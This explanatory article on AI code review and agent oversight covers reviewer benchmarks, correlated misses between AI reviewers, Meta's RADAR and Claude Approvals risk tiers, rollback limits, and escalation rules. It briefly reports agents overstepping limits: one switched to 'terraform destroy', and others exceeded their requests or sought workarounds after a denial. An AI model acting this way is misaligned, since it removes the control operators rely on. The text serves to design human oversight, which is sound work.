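The first two columns of results count a bug as found if it is among the agent's first five findings. Much of Opus 5's lead by this measure comes from its longer lists, since Opus 4.6 usually reported only two or three findings. If only the first finding counts, Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.6 shrinks from 24 percentage points to six.

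Longer lists can still be useful, since an engineer can read five comments in a few minutes. But CRBugBench doesn't measure how many of the additional findings were wrong. Each task has one known bug, so a finding about something else could be another real bug or a false alarm.

On the company's code, results fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the company's bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% of the open-source bugs. That difference explains about a fifth of the drop. The researchers suggest that the company's code also requires specialist knowledge that the models never saw in training. A private company should therefore expect the same agent to score below 71.9% on its own code.

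CRBugBench covers Python, Rust, C#, Java and JavaScript/TypeScript, but not Terraform, so it doesn't show how many infrastructure faults these agents would find.

### No human score on the same tasks

The researchers also report that people alone caught 50% of the open-source bugs, and that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1%. Neither figure measures how well people review, because half of the tasks use bugs that people caught and half use bugs that they missed. The human score would therefore be 50% however good the reviewers were. The combined figure is the half that people caught plus the agent's 64.2% of the half that they missed. The benchmark doesn't include bugs that nobody ever noticed.

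CRBugBench therefore can't show whether people or agents find more bugs overall. Human results from other tasks are not obviously better. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers who reviewed from scratch found about half of the planted faults. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of the Mozilla project in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in changes that were then approved. But the code, the bugs and the time available all differed, so these percentages aren't directly comparable.

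The benchmark shows that people and agents miss different bugs. The best agent missed about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and found nearly two-thirds of those they had missed.

### What the agents miss

Agents usually open the file with the bug, and their main difficulty is understanding what the code does wrong. Across six leading models, 95.6% of reviews opened that file and 80.2% reported something about it, but only 56.2% identified the bug. Even Opus 5 diagnosed the bug in only 75% of its reviews, though it commented on the right file in 91.9%.

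AI reviewers have more trouble finding faults in large changes and in changes that mix source code with tests and configuration. Size matters for infrastructure because agents' pull requests there are about four times as large as people's. AI reviewers also did worse on bug fixes than on new features. The researchers suspect that the reviewers focused more on whether a fix worked than on what else it might break.

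The odds of detection were about 2.6 times as high for bugs visible in the changed lines as for bugs that required other files, project knowledge or a running program to find. For example, a change might rename a setting in one file while a program elsewhere still reads the old name, and the changed lines alone would not show the bug.

Running the code can reveal such problems, but agents rarely do it. Only 8% of their steps ran anything, while 75% were for reading and searching. Opus 5 ran code somewhat more often, which helped it find a few bugs that the other models missed. When it reviewed a change to the video downloader yt-dlp, it fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the new code on them and reported that the code worked on only two of nine livestream pages.

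A misleading description can also cause agents to miss a fault. In a task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because the pull request and a code comment both described what the condition was supposed to do. In another task, Opus 5 treated the faulty line as correct and checked the rest of the file against it.

This weakness is a particular problem when a coding agent writes both the change and its description, because an agent that has misunderstood the request will probably repeat the misunderstanding in the description. Even an accurate description can mislead, as "encrypts the order database" would for the one-line edit discussed earlier, so a review agent also needs to see the Terraform plan.

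### Results with newer models

Newer models find many security flaws. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested agents on 265 changes that had each introduced a flaw. Grok 4.6 found 78.1% of the flaws, GLM 5.3 found 74.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 found 74.0%. Opus took 1.4 minutes per review at an estimated cost of $0.44, while Grok took 12.6 minutes and cost $3.20. When these three agents reviewed repaired versions of the same changes, none of them reported the original flaw, but they produced nearly as many findings as before. An engineer therefore can't take a long list of findings as a sign that a change is dangerous.

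Review agents are less reliable when they decide whether to approve a change. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All the patches passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, nearly all because they failed stricter tests. The models could run the code before accepting or rejecting each patch. Depending on the model and its effort setting, they accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong patches and rejected 6% to 20% of the correct ones.

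Some of those acceptances may have been reasonable. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, a language model judged that the original request didn't require what the stricter test checked. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer described the defect but passed the patch anyway, so a team that looks only at the verdict would miss these warnings.

If one in six incoming patches is wrong, about 83% of the patches that go through without a reviewer are correct. With Opus 5.5 reviewing at medium effort, the share rises to about 91%. Two of the three authors work at Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that puts an AI review before every submission, so they had little reason to understate this improvement.

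Companies' own tests disagree about which model reviews best. DoorDash, a delivery company, compared combinations in which one model scouts and another reviews. On its 105 test cases, a combination with Claude Fable 5 as the reviewer had the highest severity-weighted recall. In *Fable 5 review*, Flores and Vijay (2026) of CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, considered Opus 4.8 and their existing set-up safer than Fable 5 for production reviews. Vendors' benchmarks are even less useful for choosing a product, because each vendor uses its own data and comes out ahead, as Jai notes in *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*, written for the vendor DeepSource. A team can learn more by collecting 50 or so bugs from its own history and checking how many an agent finds.

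### When AI reviews AI

*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, August 2026) measured how often one AI system reviews another's work. It found an AI review on 248,641 (8.8%) of 2.83 million pull requests by coding agents, mostly from 2025 and early 2026. The number of these pull requests with an AI review rose from about 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to about 80,000 in the third.

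The same product wrote and reviewed the change in 208,145 pull requests, while a different product reviewed the change in 45,269. Some pull requests received both kinds of review. Copilot reviewed its own work especially often. Three of the four products that the researchers could compare left 58% to 65% more comments on average when reviewing their own work, which doesn't suggest that they approved it with little scrutiny. But a few pull requests with very many comments accounted for most of the gap, and the two groups of changes also differed in other ways.

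Selvanayagam and Ghaleb couldn't tell whether the reviews were correct, or whether authors and reviewers shared blind spots. Different products may run on the same model, and one product may offer several models. People may also have reviewed some of these changes.

A second AI reviewer adds protection only if it catches faults that the first one misses. Suppose two reviewers each miss 28% of faulty changes, roughly as Opus 5 did on the open-source tasks. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.28 × 0.28, or about 8%. If they fail on exactly the same changes, both miss 28%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. In between, the share that both miss is m² + r × m × (1 − m), where m is the share each reviewer misses and r is the correlation between their misses.

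| Correlation between misses | Share of faulty changes that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% |
| 0.25 | 12.9% |
| 0.5 | 17.9% |
| 1 | 28.0% |

Misses can be correlated even if the reviewers have nothing in common, because some faults are harder to see. Suppose half of the faults are easy and each of two reviewers misses 6% of them, while the other half are hard and each misses 50%. Each reviewer then misses 28% overall. If their misses were uncorrelated, about 8% of the faults would get past both reviewers, but about 13% do, because the misses are concentrated on the hard faults.

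Models that learned from similar data may make the same mistakes. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a model that writes code and a reviewer from the same model family are therefore not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one set of tests, two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Such agreement was more common among more accurate models, so the problem may persist as models improve.

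The review experiments also point to a strong correlation between AI reviewers' misses. In the Django test by Shen and colleagues, Opus at medium effort missed 26 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort missed 28. If their misses were independent, they would have had about 13 in common. They had 21 in common, a correlation of nearly 0.6. This isn't a general estimate, because both models come from Anthropic and both may have had the same good reason to accept some patches.

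The security test included models from several companies. Together, its agents found 91.3% of the 265 flaws and missed 23. Using all the agents helped, but far less than it would have if their misses had been independent. In that case, just five of the agents would together have missed only about one flaw.

Programs written separately show the same pattern. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program independently. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. In a million tests, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Using a different model does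 little to help when a request is ambiguous, since each model may misread it in the same way.

### Choosing a different reviewer

A different model can still be a better second reviewer than the same model. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing generated by Claude. Two separate Claude reviews together found 42.7% of the errors, while a Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer. Many records of the Claude reviews also lack the model's original output, which makes the result harder to trust.

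Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, found that a poorly chosen reviewer can make code worse. One model solved 116 programming problems, and another could then rewrite the solutions without running them. Claude Opus 4.7's review raised the share of GPT-5.5's solutions that were correct from 71.6% to 89.7%. GPT-5.5's review lowered Opus's share from 91.4% to 82.8%, because it broke 13 working solutions and repaired three. When Opus reviewed its own solutions, it repaired three and broke three.

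Self-review can be useful. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models recognised 70 of 89 security flaws in code they had written when asked to look for them. All 89 programs were vulnerable, however, so the test doesn't show how often the models would raise false alarms.

A team that adds a second AI reviewer should choose a capable one and count how many known bugs both reviewers miss. In CRBugBench, combining three reviews from different models improved on a single GPT-5.6 Sol review by only one to four percentage points, at more than three times the cost. Combining three Sol reviews did slightly better than mixing models. For most of the models tested, asking one agent for a more comprehensive list of bugs helped more and cost little extra.

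### What a human reviewer can add

These tests are least informative about intent. A review agent that has only the code can check whether the code is consistent, but not whether it is what somebody wanted. Attaching the original request would let the agent catch a mistake like the one-day backups described earlier, but wouldn't help with requirements that nobody wrote down, such as an accountant's need to recover last month's orders. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026), coding agents completed 60.7% of their tasks on average but prevented only 14.8% of the defects that the task descriptions didn't mention. People overlook unstated requirements too, but a reviewer who works with the accountant might know about this one.

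A team can write down some of what its engineers know about the project and give it to the agent, as CRBugBench recommends. But somebody has to notice what is missing from those notes, and a reviewer who knows the system may recognise a problem that nobody has thought to record.

People also use reviews for more than finding faults. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. More than 95% of the AI agents' comments were about defects in the code or ways to improve it. Human reviewers also asked questions to understand the change, discussed how to test it and shared knowledge. The study covers current practice, and agents might review differently if given different instructions.

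The benchmarks don't test whether a reviewer can recognise a change that shouldn't be made. CRBugBench uses only changes that a project merged and counts a bug only if somebody later confirmed it, so a well-written feature that nobody needed would count as having no fault.

An agent can sometimes raise this question too, as Grigorev's did before he combined his two websites. But he could overrule the agent, whereas a colleague whose approval he needed might have stopped the change before anyone wrote any Terraform.

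## Which changes a person still reads

A team that gets more changes than its people can read has to choose which ones they will read. One way is to sort the changes into risk tiers, each with a set amount of human review. For example, a team might merge a spelling correction in a help page with no human review, ask one person to read a change to its search page, and ask two to read a change to its billing code. The team sets these requirements in advance, and a rule or a program then assigns each change to a tier.

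The argument for risk tiers has four premises:

1. A team can predict before the merge which changes are likely to do harm.
2. A person who read the low-risk changes would prevent little harm.
3. Reviewers spend the time they save on the risky changes.
4. The team can quickly undo any harmful change that gets through.

If all four conditions are true, a team can stop reading its low-risk changes and become safer. If reviewers use the saved time to write more code instead, the team gets faster but not safer. And if the team can't undo mistakes quickly, a single change put in the wrong tier can do enough harm to outweigh the benefit of all the time saved.

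### How Meta's RADAR sorts changes

RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) is Meta's system for merging low-risk changes without waiting for a person. Adams and colleagues at Meta describe it as a series of filters, and a change that fails any of them goes to a human reviewer.

RADAR starts with the source of the change, which determines the later filters:

| Source of the change | Risk score needed | AI review of each change | Human review if the change passes |
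|---|---|---|---|
| A tool that applies a fixed rule | None | No | None |
| An AI agent following a runbook with a strong safety record | Among the safest 50% | Yes | None, but a person can object during a delay |
| Other AI-written changes | Among the safest 20% | Yes | None, but a person can object during a delay |
| A person | Among the safest 5%, by default | Yes | After the merge, or none if the change meets stricter criteria |

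A tool with a fixed rule makes predictable changes, such as replacing an old command with its new name everywhere, so Meta reviews the rule once instead of every change. An AI agent may handle each case differently, so RADAR checks the agent's changes one by one. The deletion in this example comes from a runbook, a stored set of instructions that an agent follows for one kind of task.

Next, RADAR checks the runbook's track record. Over the past 60 days, its changes must have caused no production incidents (failures in the live service), and people must have reverted or rejected few of them. The runbook also needs a minimum number of merged changes. Meta sets a daily limit for each runbook, ranging from 10 to 2,000 changes. It permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that work on sensitive code.

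RADAR also excludes open-source code, code that requires additional reviews, and code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on companies' financial reporting. If the unused function is in code covered by the Act, a person has to review the deletion, however harmless it looks.

A machine-learning model then gives the change a risk score, which estimates how likely it is to cause a production incident or other harm. Meta's default threshold is strictest for changes written by people, even though agents are the newer source of risk. This is probably because a runbook makes the same kind of change repeatedly, so its past changes help predict how risky the next one is. Thresholds also vary within Meta. One organisation has set its threshold for automated changes so loosely that the score hardly filters them, and it relies on the AI review instead.

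In that review, a language model reads the code and sorts each part of the change into kinds that Meta considers safe or risky. Safe kinds include formatting, extra logging and the removal of unused code. The model accepts the deletion only if it finds only safe kinds and rates its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. If it finds signs of a bug, a security flaw or a large structural change, the deletion goes to a person.

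The approved deletion then waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it. This is monitoring rather than approval, because the deletion goes ahead if nobody acts. The delay's usefulness depends on whether anyone checks the pending deletions, and Adams and colleagues don't report how long it lasts or how often people object.

If a person's change passes the filters, they can merge it immediately and have a colleague read it afterwards, or wait for a reviewer as before. If the change also meets the stricter criteria, nobody has to read it afterwards. Authors must belong to a team with an on-call rotation, so that somebody is available if the change causes problems.

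### RADAR's low incident rate

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, or about 62%. Adams and colleagues report that the changes it merged were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. These differences are too large to be due to chance.

But RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to do harm, so the ratios don't show that its review is as good as a person's. Selection can make a large difference. The paper gives the example of a risk-score setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents.

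Suppose 100 of 100,000 changes cause incidents. The score flags 10,000 changes, of which 60 cause incidents, or one in 167. Of the 90,000 it doesn't flag, 40 cause incidents, or one in 2,250. The flagged group is therefore 13.5 times as risky as the rest before RADAR has reviewed anything. RADAR's other filters, such as the 60 days without an incident, should widen the gap. If they widened it about fourfold, selection alone would produce a fiftyfold difference, even if the AI review never caught a fault.

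The ratios also depend on which changes are counted. Adams and colleagues include every change RADAR reviewed, even the 38% it didn't merge, and a change that never merges can't cause an incident. If none of those changes ever merged, the revert rate for the merged ones would be 54% of the rate for other changes, rather than a third, and the incident rate would be about one thirty-first of the rate for other changes. If people later reviewed and merged some of them, the ratios partly reflect human review. Adams and colleagues don't distinguish these cases.

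The low incident rate still helps decide what people should read, because reading a set of changes can't prevent more incidents than those changes would otherwise cause. If RADAR's changes cause incidents at one thirty-first of the usual rate, an hour spent reading other changes will probably prevent more incidents than an hour spent reading RADAR's. This supports the premise that reading low-risk changes adds little, at least for preventing harm serious enough to count as an incident. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that teams may fix some faults without recording an incident.

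The results are weaker evidence of how far a company can relax its thresholds. Meta once widened the eligible group from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues conclude that safety didn't suffer. But the ratios they cite cover the whole period, so they wouldn't necessarily show a rise in incidents after the threshold changed. To support the conclusion, they would need to report separate incident rates for before and after the change.

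### Limits of prediction

In the example with 100,000 changes, the score doesn't flag 40 of the 100 harmful ones. A score can rank changes very well and still leave a large share of the harm in the low-risk group, because that group is much bigger. A team that merges those changes unread needs some other protection against the 40 harmful ones.

A risk score may also become less accurate once people stop reading changes. Meta presumably trained its score on past changes, most of which a person had reviewed, so the score would predict which changes cause incidents even after human review. If reviewers caught most faults in a certain kind of change, that kind would look safe in the training data but could become dangerous once nobody reads it.

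A percentile threshold can also let through riskier changes without anyone relaxing it. Half of all changes are always in the safest 50%, even if agents' work has become riskier overall. RADAR could have this problem unless Meta compares new changes with an older, fixed set. A limit on the estimated probability of harm would avoid it, provided the estimates are accurate.

Size is an even simpler basis for tiers, but it isn't enough on its own. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which introduced the company's AI reviewer in March 2026, reported that the reviewer raised an average of 7.5 issues in the company's own pull requests of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 in those of fewer than 50. Large pull requests clearly deserve more attention, but these figures work out at more than one issue per 100 lines in the small ones and less than 0.75 in the large ones. Splitting work into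 small changes therefore doesn't necessarily make it safer to merge unread.

One of the small changes was a single line in a production service. It looked like the kind of routine change engineers normally approve quickly, but it would have prevented users or programs from logging in. Tiers based on line count would have put it in the lowest-risk group, along with the one-line edit that replaces a database.

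### What a reader adds to a low-risk change

The same one-line change also suggests that human reading can add little. The AI reviewer flagged it as critical, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught the fault alone. A person who skimmed the change and approved it would have spent time without protecting the service.

RADAR's incidents may support the same conclusion. Adams and colleagues say in a footnote that experts manually examined every incident. The wording is unclear, but it seems to mean that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of the faults. Faults usually look easier to spot in hindsight, so this finding would be fairly strong evidence. But Meta doesn't give the number of incidents, and the finding means much less if there were only two or three.

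Both examples concern faults, but people who read low-risk changes also learn how the code works. Adams and colleagues accept that automated review reduces this learning. They mention an analysis that found the trade-off favourable for now, because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people usually review. They give no figures from the analysis, and they expect the balance to shift as RADAR handles more changes.

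According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), nobody on the Claude Code team keeps a complete picture of the codebase in their head. This was probably true of many large programs before AI. For risk tiers, the important question is whether somebody still understands each part that a person must approve.

### The Claude Code team's process

Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's code. The team's checks begin before a pull request exists. Claude runs the tests and the build, and a second agent reviews the change without seeing the conversation in which the first agent wrote it. Wang compares this continuous review to a spellchecker that works while someone types.

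Once the author opens the pull request, automated tests must pass on every platform the program supports. Several agents then look for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each finding, and the author sees only the findings that pass the vote. A separate AI review checks for security flaws. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge.

A model called a classifier sorts changes by risk and determines whether each one needs approval from zero, one or two people. Changes to some parts of the codebase always need a person's approval, which protects the most sensitive code even when the classifier misclassifies a change.

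Approved changes go into a merge queue, where the tests run again with each change added to the latest version of the shared code. This second run can catch changes that pass their tests separately but break the program together. It is the same precaution as making a new Terraform plan just before the apply step.

After the merge, a new feature is usually behind a flag, a setting that turns part of a program on or off without a new release. Anthropic's employees use the feature first, followed by customers on the latest version and later by those on the stable version. The author and the engineer on duty watch for problems and can turn off the flag, fix the fault or revert the change.

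The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved. That person can be the author, so a change can meet this goal without anyone else reading it. The team watches the rates of reverts and incidents to check that it isn't cutting human involvement too much. Wang argues that if these rates rise, the team hasn't saved any human time, because people spend it on repairs instead.

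Wang reports that between June and September 2026, the number of pull requests the team merged more than doubled, and the proportion it reverted fell by over 40%. This is encouraging, but there was no control group. The team's models, tests and mix of work may all have changed over those months, so the figures can't show what the tiers contributed. Anthropic also sells the review tool and uses these results to promote it.

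The number of reverts can rise even as their share of merges falls. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the number of reverted changes would have risen by 20%. The share can also fall for reasons unrelated to the quality of the changes. Engineers can deal with a bad change without reverting it, either by switching off a flag or by repairing the fault with a new change. A team that gets better at both will report fewer reverts even if it merges just as many faults.

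In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the blogger paddo (2026) calls this a good process but points out that every AI reviewer in it is Claude. In paddo's own logs, a different model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. These are one developer's records, and they don't show how many of the bugs a second Claude review would have found. They fit the earlier evidence that similar reviewers miss many of the same faults. Shared misses matter more for a change that no person reads, because only the tests and the gradual release remain to catch them.

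InfoQ describes a pull request at Anthropic that went through more than fifty rounds of automated review overnight. An agent can keep responding to findings for as long as the reviewer keeps producing them, so a team needs to limit the number of rounds or have a person decide when the change is good enough.

### Where the saved time goes

It is plausible that people should focus on risky changes, because their attention is limited. *A practical guide to risk-based code review*, published by the software vendor Cortex, cites a study at Cisco in which reviewers caught far fewer defects after reading more than 200 to 400 lines in one sitting. A reviewer who skips 20 harmless changes should be fresher for a dangerous one.

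Neither company has shown that this happens. Adams and colleagues report that the median time in review was 35% lower for RADAR's changes than for changes reviewed by people. That benefits the low-risk changes, but it doesn't show that high-risk changes got a faster or more thorough review. They also report a reduction of "over 330%" in the time to close a change, which is impossible because a 100% reduction would already bring the time to zero.

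Growth in the number of changes may use up the saved time. After the 51% rise at Meta, a developer who used to submit 100 changes now submits 151, so RADAR has to take over 51 of them, about a third, to bring the number for human review back to 100. Reviewers have extra time for risky changes only if RADAR takes over more than that, and they may not have it even then, because people's changes have also become longer.

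The Claude Code team's stated aim is to use as little human review time as it can without more reverts or incidents. It doesn't promise that the saved time will go to other reviews. Wang wants to keep people's attention for problems that only people can solve, but some of those problems will be new features rather than risky pull requests. That may be a good use of engineers' time, but it means the tiers have to be safe without extra scrutiny of the top tier.

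To check where the saved time goes, a company can use data it already has to compare how long reviewers spend on changes in the highest tier, and how many serious faults they find there, before and after it introduces tiers. If neither figure rises, the tiers have saved time without making the risky changes safer.

### From "a human call" to automatic approval

When Anthropic launched Code Review in March 2026, it wrote that the tool wouldn't approve pull requests because "that's still a human call". By then, the share of Anthropic's own pull requests with substantive review comments had risen from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as wrong.

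Eight months later, Anthropic began selling automatic approval. *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026), published on 23 November, describes a set of three tools. Code Review reports faults, PR Steward fixes them and any failed tests, and Claude Approvals determines whether the pull request has the approvals it needs. Claude can approve routine changes itself if the team's policy allows it. PR Steward and Claude Approvals are still in beta, and Anthropic warns that Claude Ship may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities.

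*Claude Approvals*, Anthropic's documentation for the product, describes the policy, which is a file in the team's repository. Each rule specifies which files it covers, how many people must approve a change to them, and whether Claude may approve. If several rules cover a change, the strictest one applies. A rule can also depend on facts such as the number of changed lines, or on a model's judgement of how risky the change is. In one example, changes to billing code need approval from two people, while changes to test data need approval from one person once Code Review has passed them.

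Some policies require less review than they seem to. The author of a change can count as one of the required people, so a rule that requires two may need only one colleague, and a rule that requires one may need nobody else. If the rule requires no one, a pull request written by an agent can merge before any person has seen it. Claude can also approve a change that no AI has reviewed, because the rule that lets it approve doesn't start a Code Review. To prevent this, the team has to require a successful review as a separate condition.

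For infrastructure, a rule based on which files changed is safer than one based on apparent risk. A model given only the line that encrypts the order database might put the change in the lowest tier, while a rule that requires a colleague's approval for every Terraform file would send it to a person. A team can relax that rule for changes whose plan is harmless. But Claude Approvals can't use the results of automated tests in its conditions, so a team that checks its Terraform plans in those tests has to keep that check as a separate requirement in GitHub.

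The policy file needs protection too. Anyone who can merge a policy file into the main version of the code can turn on Claude Approvals. The tool reads the policy from the main version, so a pull request can't loosen the rules for its own approval. But once somebody merges a looser policy, it applies to later changes. Requiring two people for changes to the policy file would guard against this, as long as at least one of them isn't the author.

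Some of Anthropic's advice to customers is more cautious. *AI in the PR review loop*, an undated lesson from its online course, tells teams to require approval from a code owner, the person responsible for that part of the code, alongside the AI's review. Internally, Anthropic has extended self-approval beyond pull requests. After gaining confidence in Claude's risk assessments, it began letting teams approve their own projects in security review if Claude rates the launch as low-risk enough.

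### How quickly a team can undo a mistake

Risk tiers depend heavily on gradual release and rollback. If an unread change breaks something for 1% of users, and the team notices and switches it off within ten minutes, the mistake does little harm. Gradual release and rollback work best when the fault appears soon after release, the previous version is still usable, and stopping the faulty code also stops the damage. The last condition often fails for infrastructure, since stopping the code that deleted a database doesn't restore the data. A Microsoft outage in November 2026 showed that the other two conditions can also fail.

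In July, Microsoft installed a Windows fix on the gateway servers that connect people to their email and many other Microsoft 365 services. The fix had passed load tests, which check how a system copes with heavy use, and it ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. But Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports that it contained a fault that made parts of a Windows process delay each other while waiting for the same resource. Under heavy load, this used up a server's processor and memory. The fault was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, and Microsoft had tested mostly on weaker ones.

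Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that together triggered the fault on 12 November. Planned maintenance had reduced the number of available servers, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the gateways that carry email, and North American use was at its daily peak. The system would normally have coped with all three at once. Microsoft's preliminary report had attributed the nearly 14% drop in capacity to an unrelated problem the day before.

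When a server stopped responding, an automatic safety mechanism sent its traffic to healthy servers, which then failed under the extra load. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. According to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), the barriers meant to keep the failure within one region also didn't work.

Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive whom Constantin quotes, said that rollback, feature flags and "flighting", the company's term for gradual release, couldn't quickly reverse a fault several months old. After three months, the previous version would presumably have lacked many later changes that the service needed. Engineers instead had to write a new update that restored the faulty code's old behaviour.

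The engineers began installing it at 7:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours after the outage began. Waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they restarted, so the engineers brought them back in batches. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, the disruption ended at 16:10 UTC that day, almost 24 hours after it started.

A person who read the fix before the merge might have spotted the fault, but only if they had considered how the code would behave on many cores under extreme load. A risk score trained on past incidents might have flagged the fix because it affected a gateway that many services share. But approval by two people would have helped only if one of them had asked for tests on the newer servers. Gradual release couldn't reveal the fault because the three conditions didn't occur together until November.

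A change to a system like this needs more than a high tier. Its tests have to use the same kind of hardware and load as the live service. The team can also add a switch that turns off just the new code, and keep the switch for as long as the code is in use, so that engineers don't have to write a reversal during an outage. A limit on how much traffic moves away from failing servers, like the one AWS announced after its DynamoDB failure, can keep some of the service running while people work out the cause.

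The outage shows a problem with judging ordinary changes by whether they were reverted or caused an incident. The day before it failed, Microsoft's fix would have counted as a success on both measures. Recent changes look a little safer than they are because some of their faults haven't appeared yet. RADAR's 60-day track record has the same limitation. A runbook could have introduced a fault like Microsoft's and still have had a perfect record when it qualified for lighter review.

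### Checking the lowest tier

A team can estimate how many faults its lowest tier lets through by having people read a random sample of the changes in that tier. Reviewers who pick changes themselves will probably choose the suspicious ones, which would skew the estimate. If people read the sample before the merge, the team can also stop any faulty changes they find.

Suppose 1,000 changes a month merge unread, and each month a colleague reads 50 others that the rules would also have let through. If none of the first 50 contains a serious fault, the share of unread changes that do could still be as high as about 6%, or 60 a month. If six months pass and none of the 300 changes read contains one, the upper limit falls to about 1%, or ten a month. These limits assume that the reader finds every serious fault. If readers find only half, as the developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment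 did, the limits double.

Whether ten faulty changes a month are acceptable depends on the harm they can cause. They probably are in help-page wording, but they aren't in permissions, so the team should sample each kind of change separately. Sampling is also unlikely to catch rare disasters. If one change in 10,000 deletes data, a sample of 300 will almost certainly miss it, and the team has to rely on deletion protection and limited credentials instead.

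The team can check whether the sorting works by reading a similar sample from the next tier up. If people find as many serious faults in the supposedly low-risk changes as in those above them, the classifier isn't separating the two groups, and the team should go back to reading both. The observe mode in Anthropic's Claude Approvals makes this comparison easier to start. It shows what the policy would decide while people continue to approve changes, so the team can count how many of the changes the policy would have let through need a correction.

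## When an agent must stop and ask

Escalation means passing a decision from an automated process to a person, or from one person to another with more authority. It happens only when a case requires a decision that the agent, or the person in charge of it, is not authorized to make. Routine approval, by contrast, does not depend on the case. For example, a team may require a person to approve every production apply, whatever the plan contains.

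Under the earlier rule that lets disks grow up to 500 gigabytes, an agent can enlarge the order database's disk without asking anyone. If the plan would also replace the database, the deployment system stops and passes the decision to the engineer on duty. If that engineer has no authority to put customers' orders at risk, they pass it to whoever is responsible for the data. Risk tiers sort changes before the merge, but cases like this often appear after the agent has started work.

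### The choices behind an escalation rule

The team first has to decide what should make the agent stop and ask. Atlassian, which sells the Jira work-tracking software, advises in its guide *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira* against relying on an agent to judge its own confidence. It recommends triggers the team sets in advance, such as missing information or a change above a certain size. For infrastructure, a program can check whether a plan deletes something that holds data, widens permissions or touches a resource the original request didn't mention.

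The last of these triggers is necessary even with access limits, which can seem to make it redundant. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, several participants described agents that stayed inside the allowed workspace but did more than they had been asked to do. An agent should also ask before changing its method. Grigorev's agent, for example, switched from deleting duplicates on a list to running "terraform destroy". A rule requiring approval to delete anything outside the list would have made it stop first.

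The agent should send its request to one named person who knows the system and has the authority to refuse, with a deputy in case that person is away. If the request goes to a channel with 30 members, each may expect someone else to answer. Timing matters too. In the interviews reported in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's chart for another purpose.

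How long a request can wait depends on when the delay starts to do harm and when the plan goes out of date. If nobody answers in that time, the safe default is to run nothing. Meta's RADAR does the opposite for some low-risk changes, which go ahead unless somebody objects. That may suit the removal of unused code, but with a database it would let an agent delete data because nobody had read the request.

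Stopping can also cause harm. An agent that stops halfway through moving orders to a new database may leave them split between the old one and the new one, so it should ask before the first step of any sequence that it can't safely pause. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another way to finish a task after someone denies a request, so a refusal should make clear what it covers. For example, "Don't delete the database" is a better answer than a bare "no" to one command.

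For the team with the order database, the rules might look like this:

| Trigger | Who decides | How long the request waits | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan deletes or replaces a database | The person responsible for the data, then a deputy | One working day each | The plan expires |
| The plan widens permissions | A security engineer | Two working days | The plan expires |
| The request doesn't say how long to keep backups | The person who asked for the database | One week | The change stays a draft |
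| The disk will be full within the hour | The engineer on duty, by phone | Ten minutes | Only growth that the 500-gigabyte rule already allows |

### Why frequent requests lose their value

If 99 of 100 requests are harmless, someone who approves all of them unread will be right 99 times. Reading carefully takes effort and almost never changes the decision, so people have little reason to keep doing it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the coding agent's permission requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes OpenAI users approving commands they don't fully understand. Anthropic and OpenAI now both let a second model decide routine requests.

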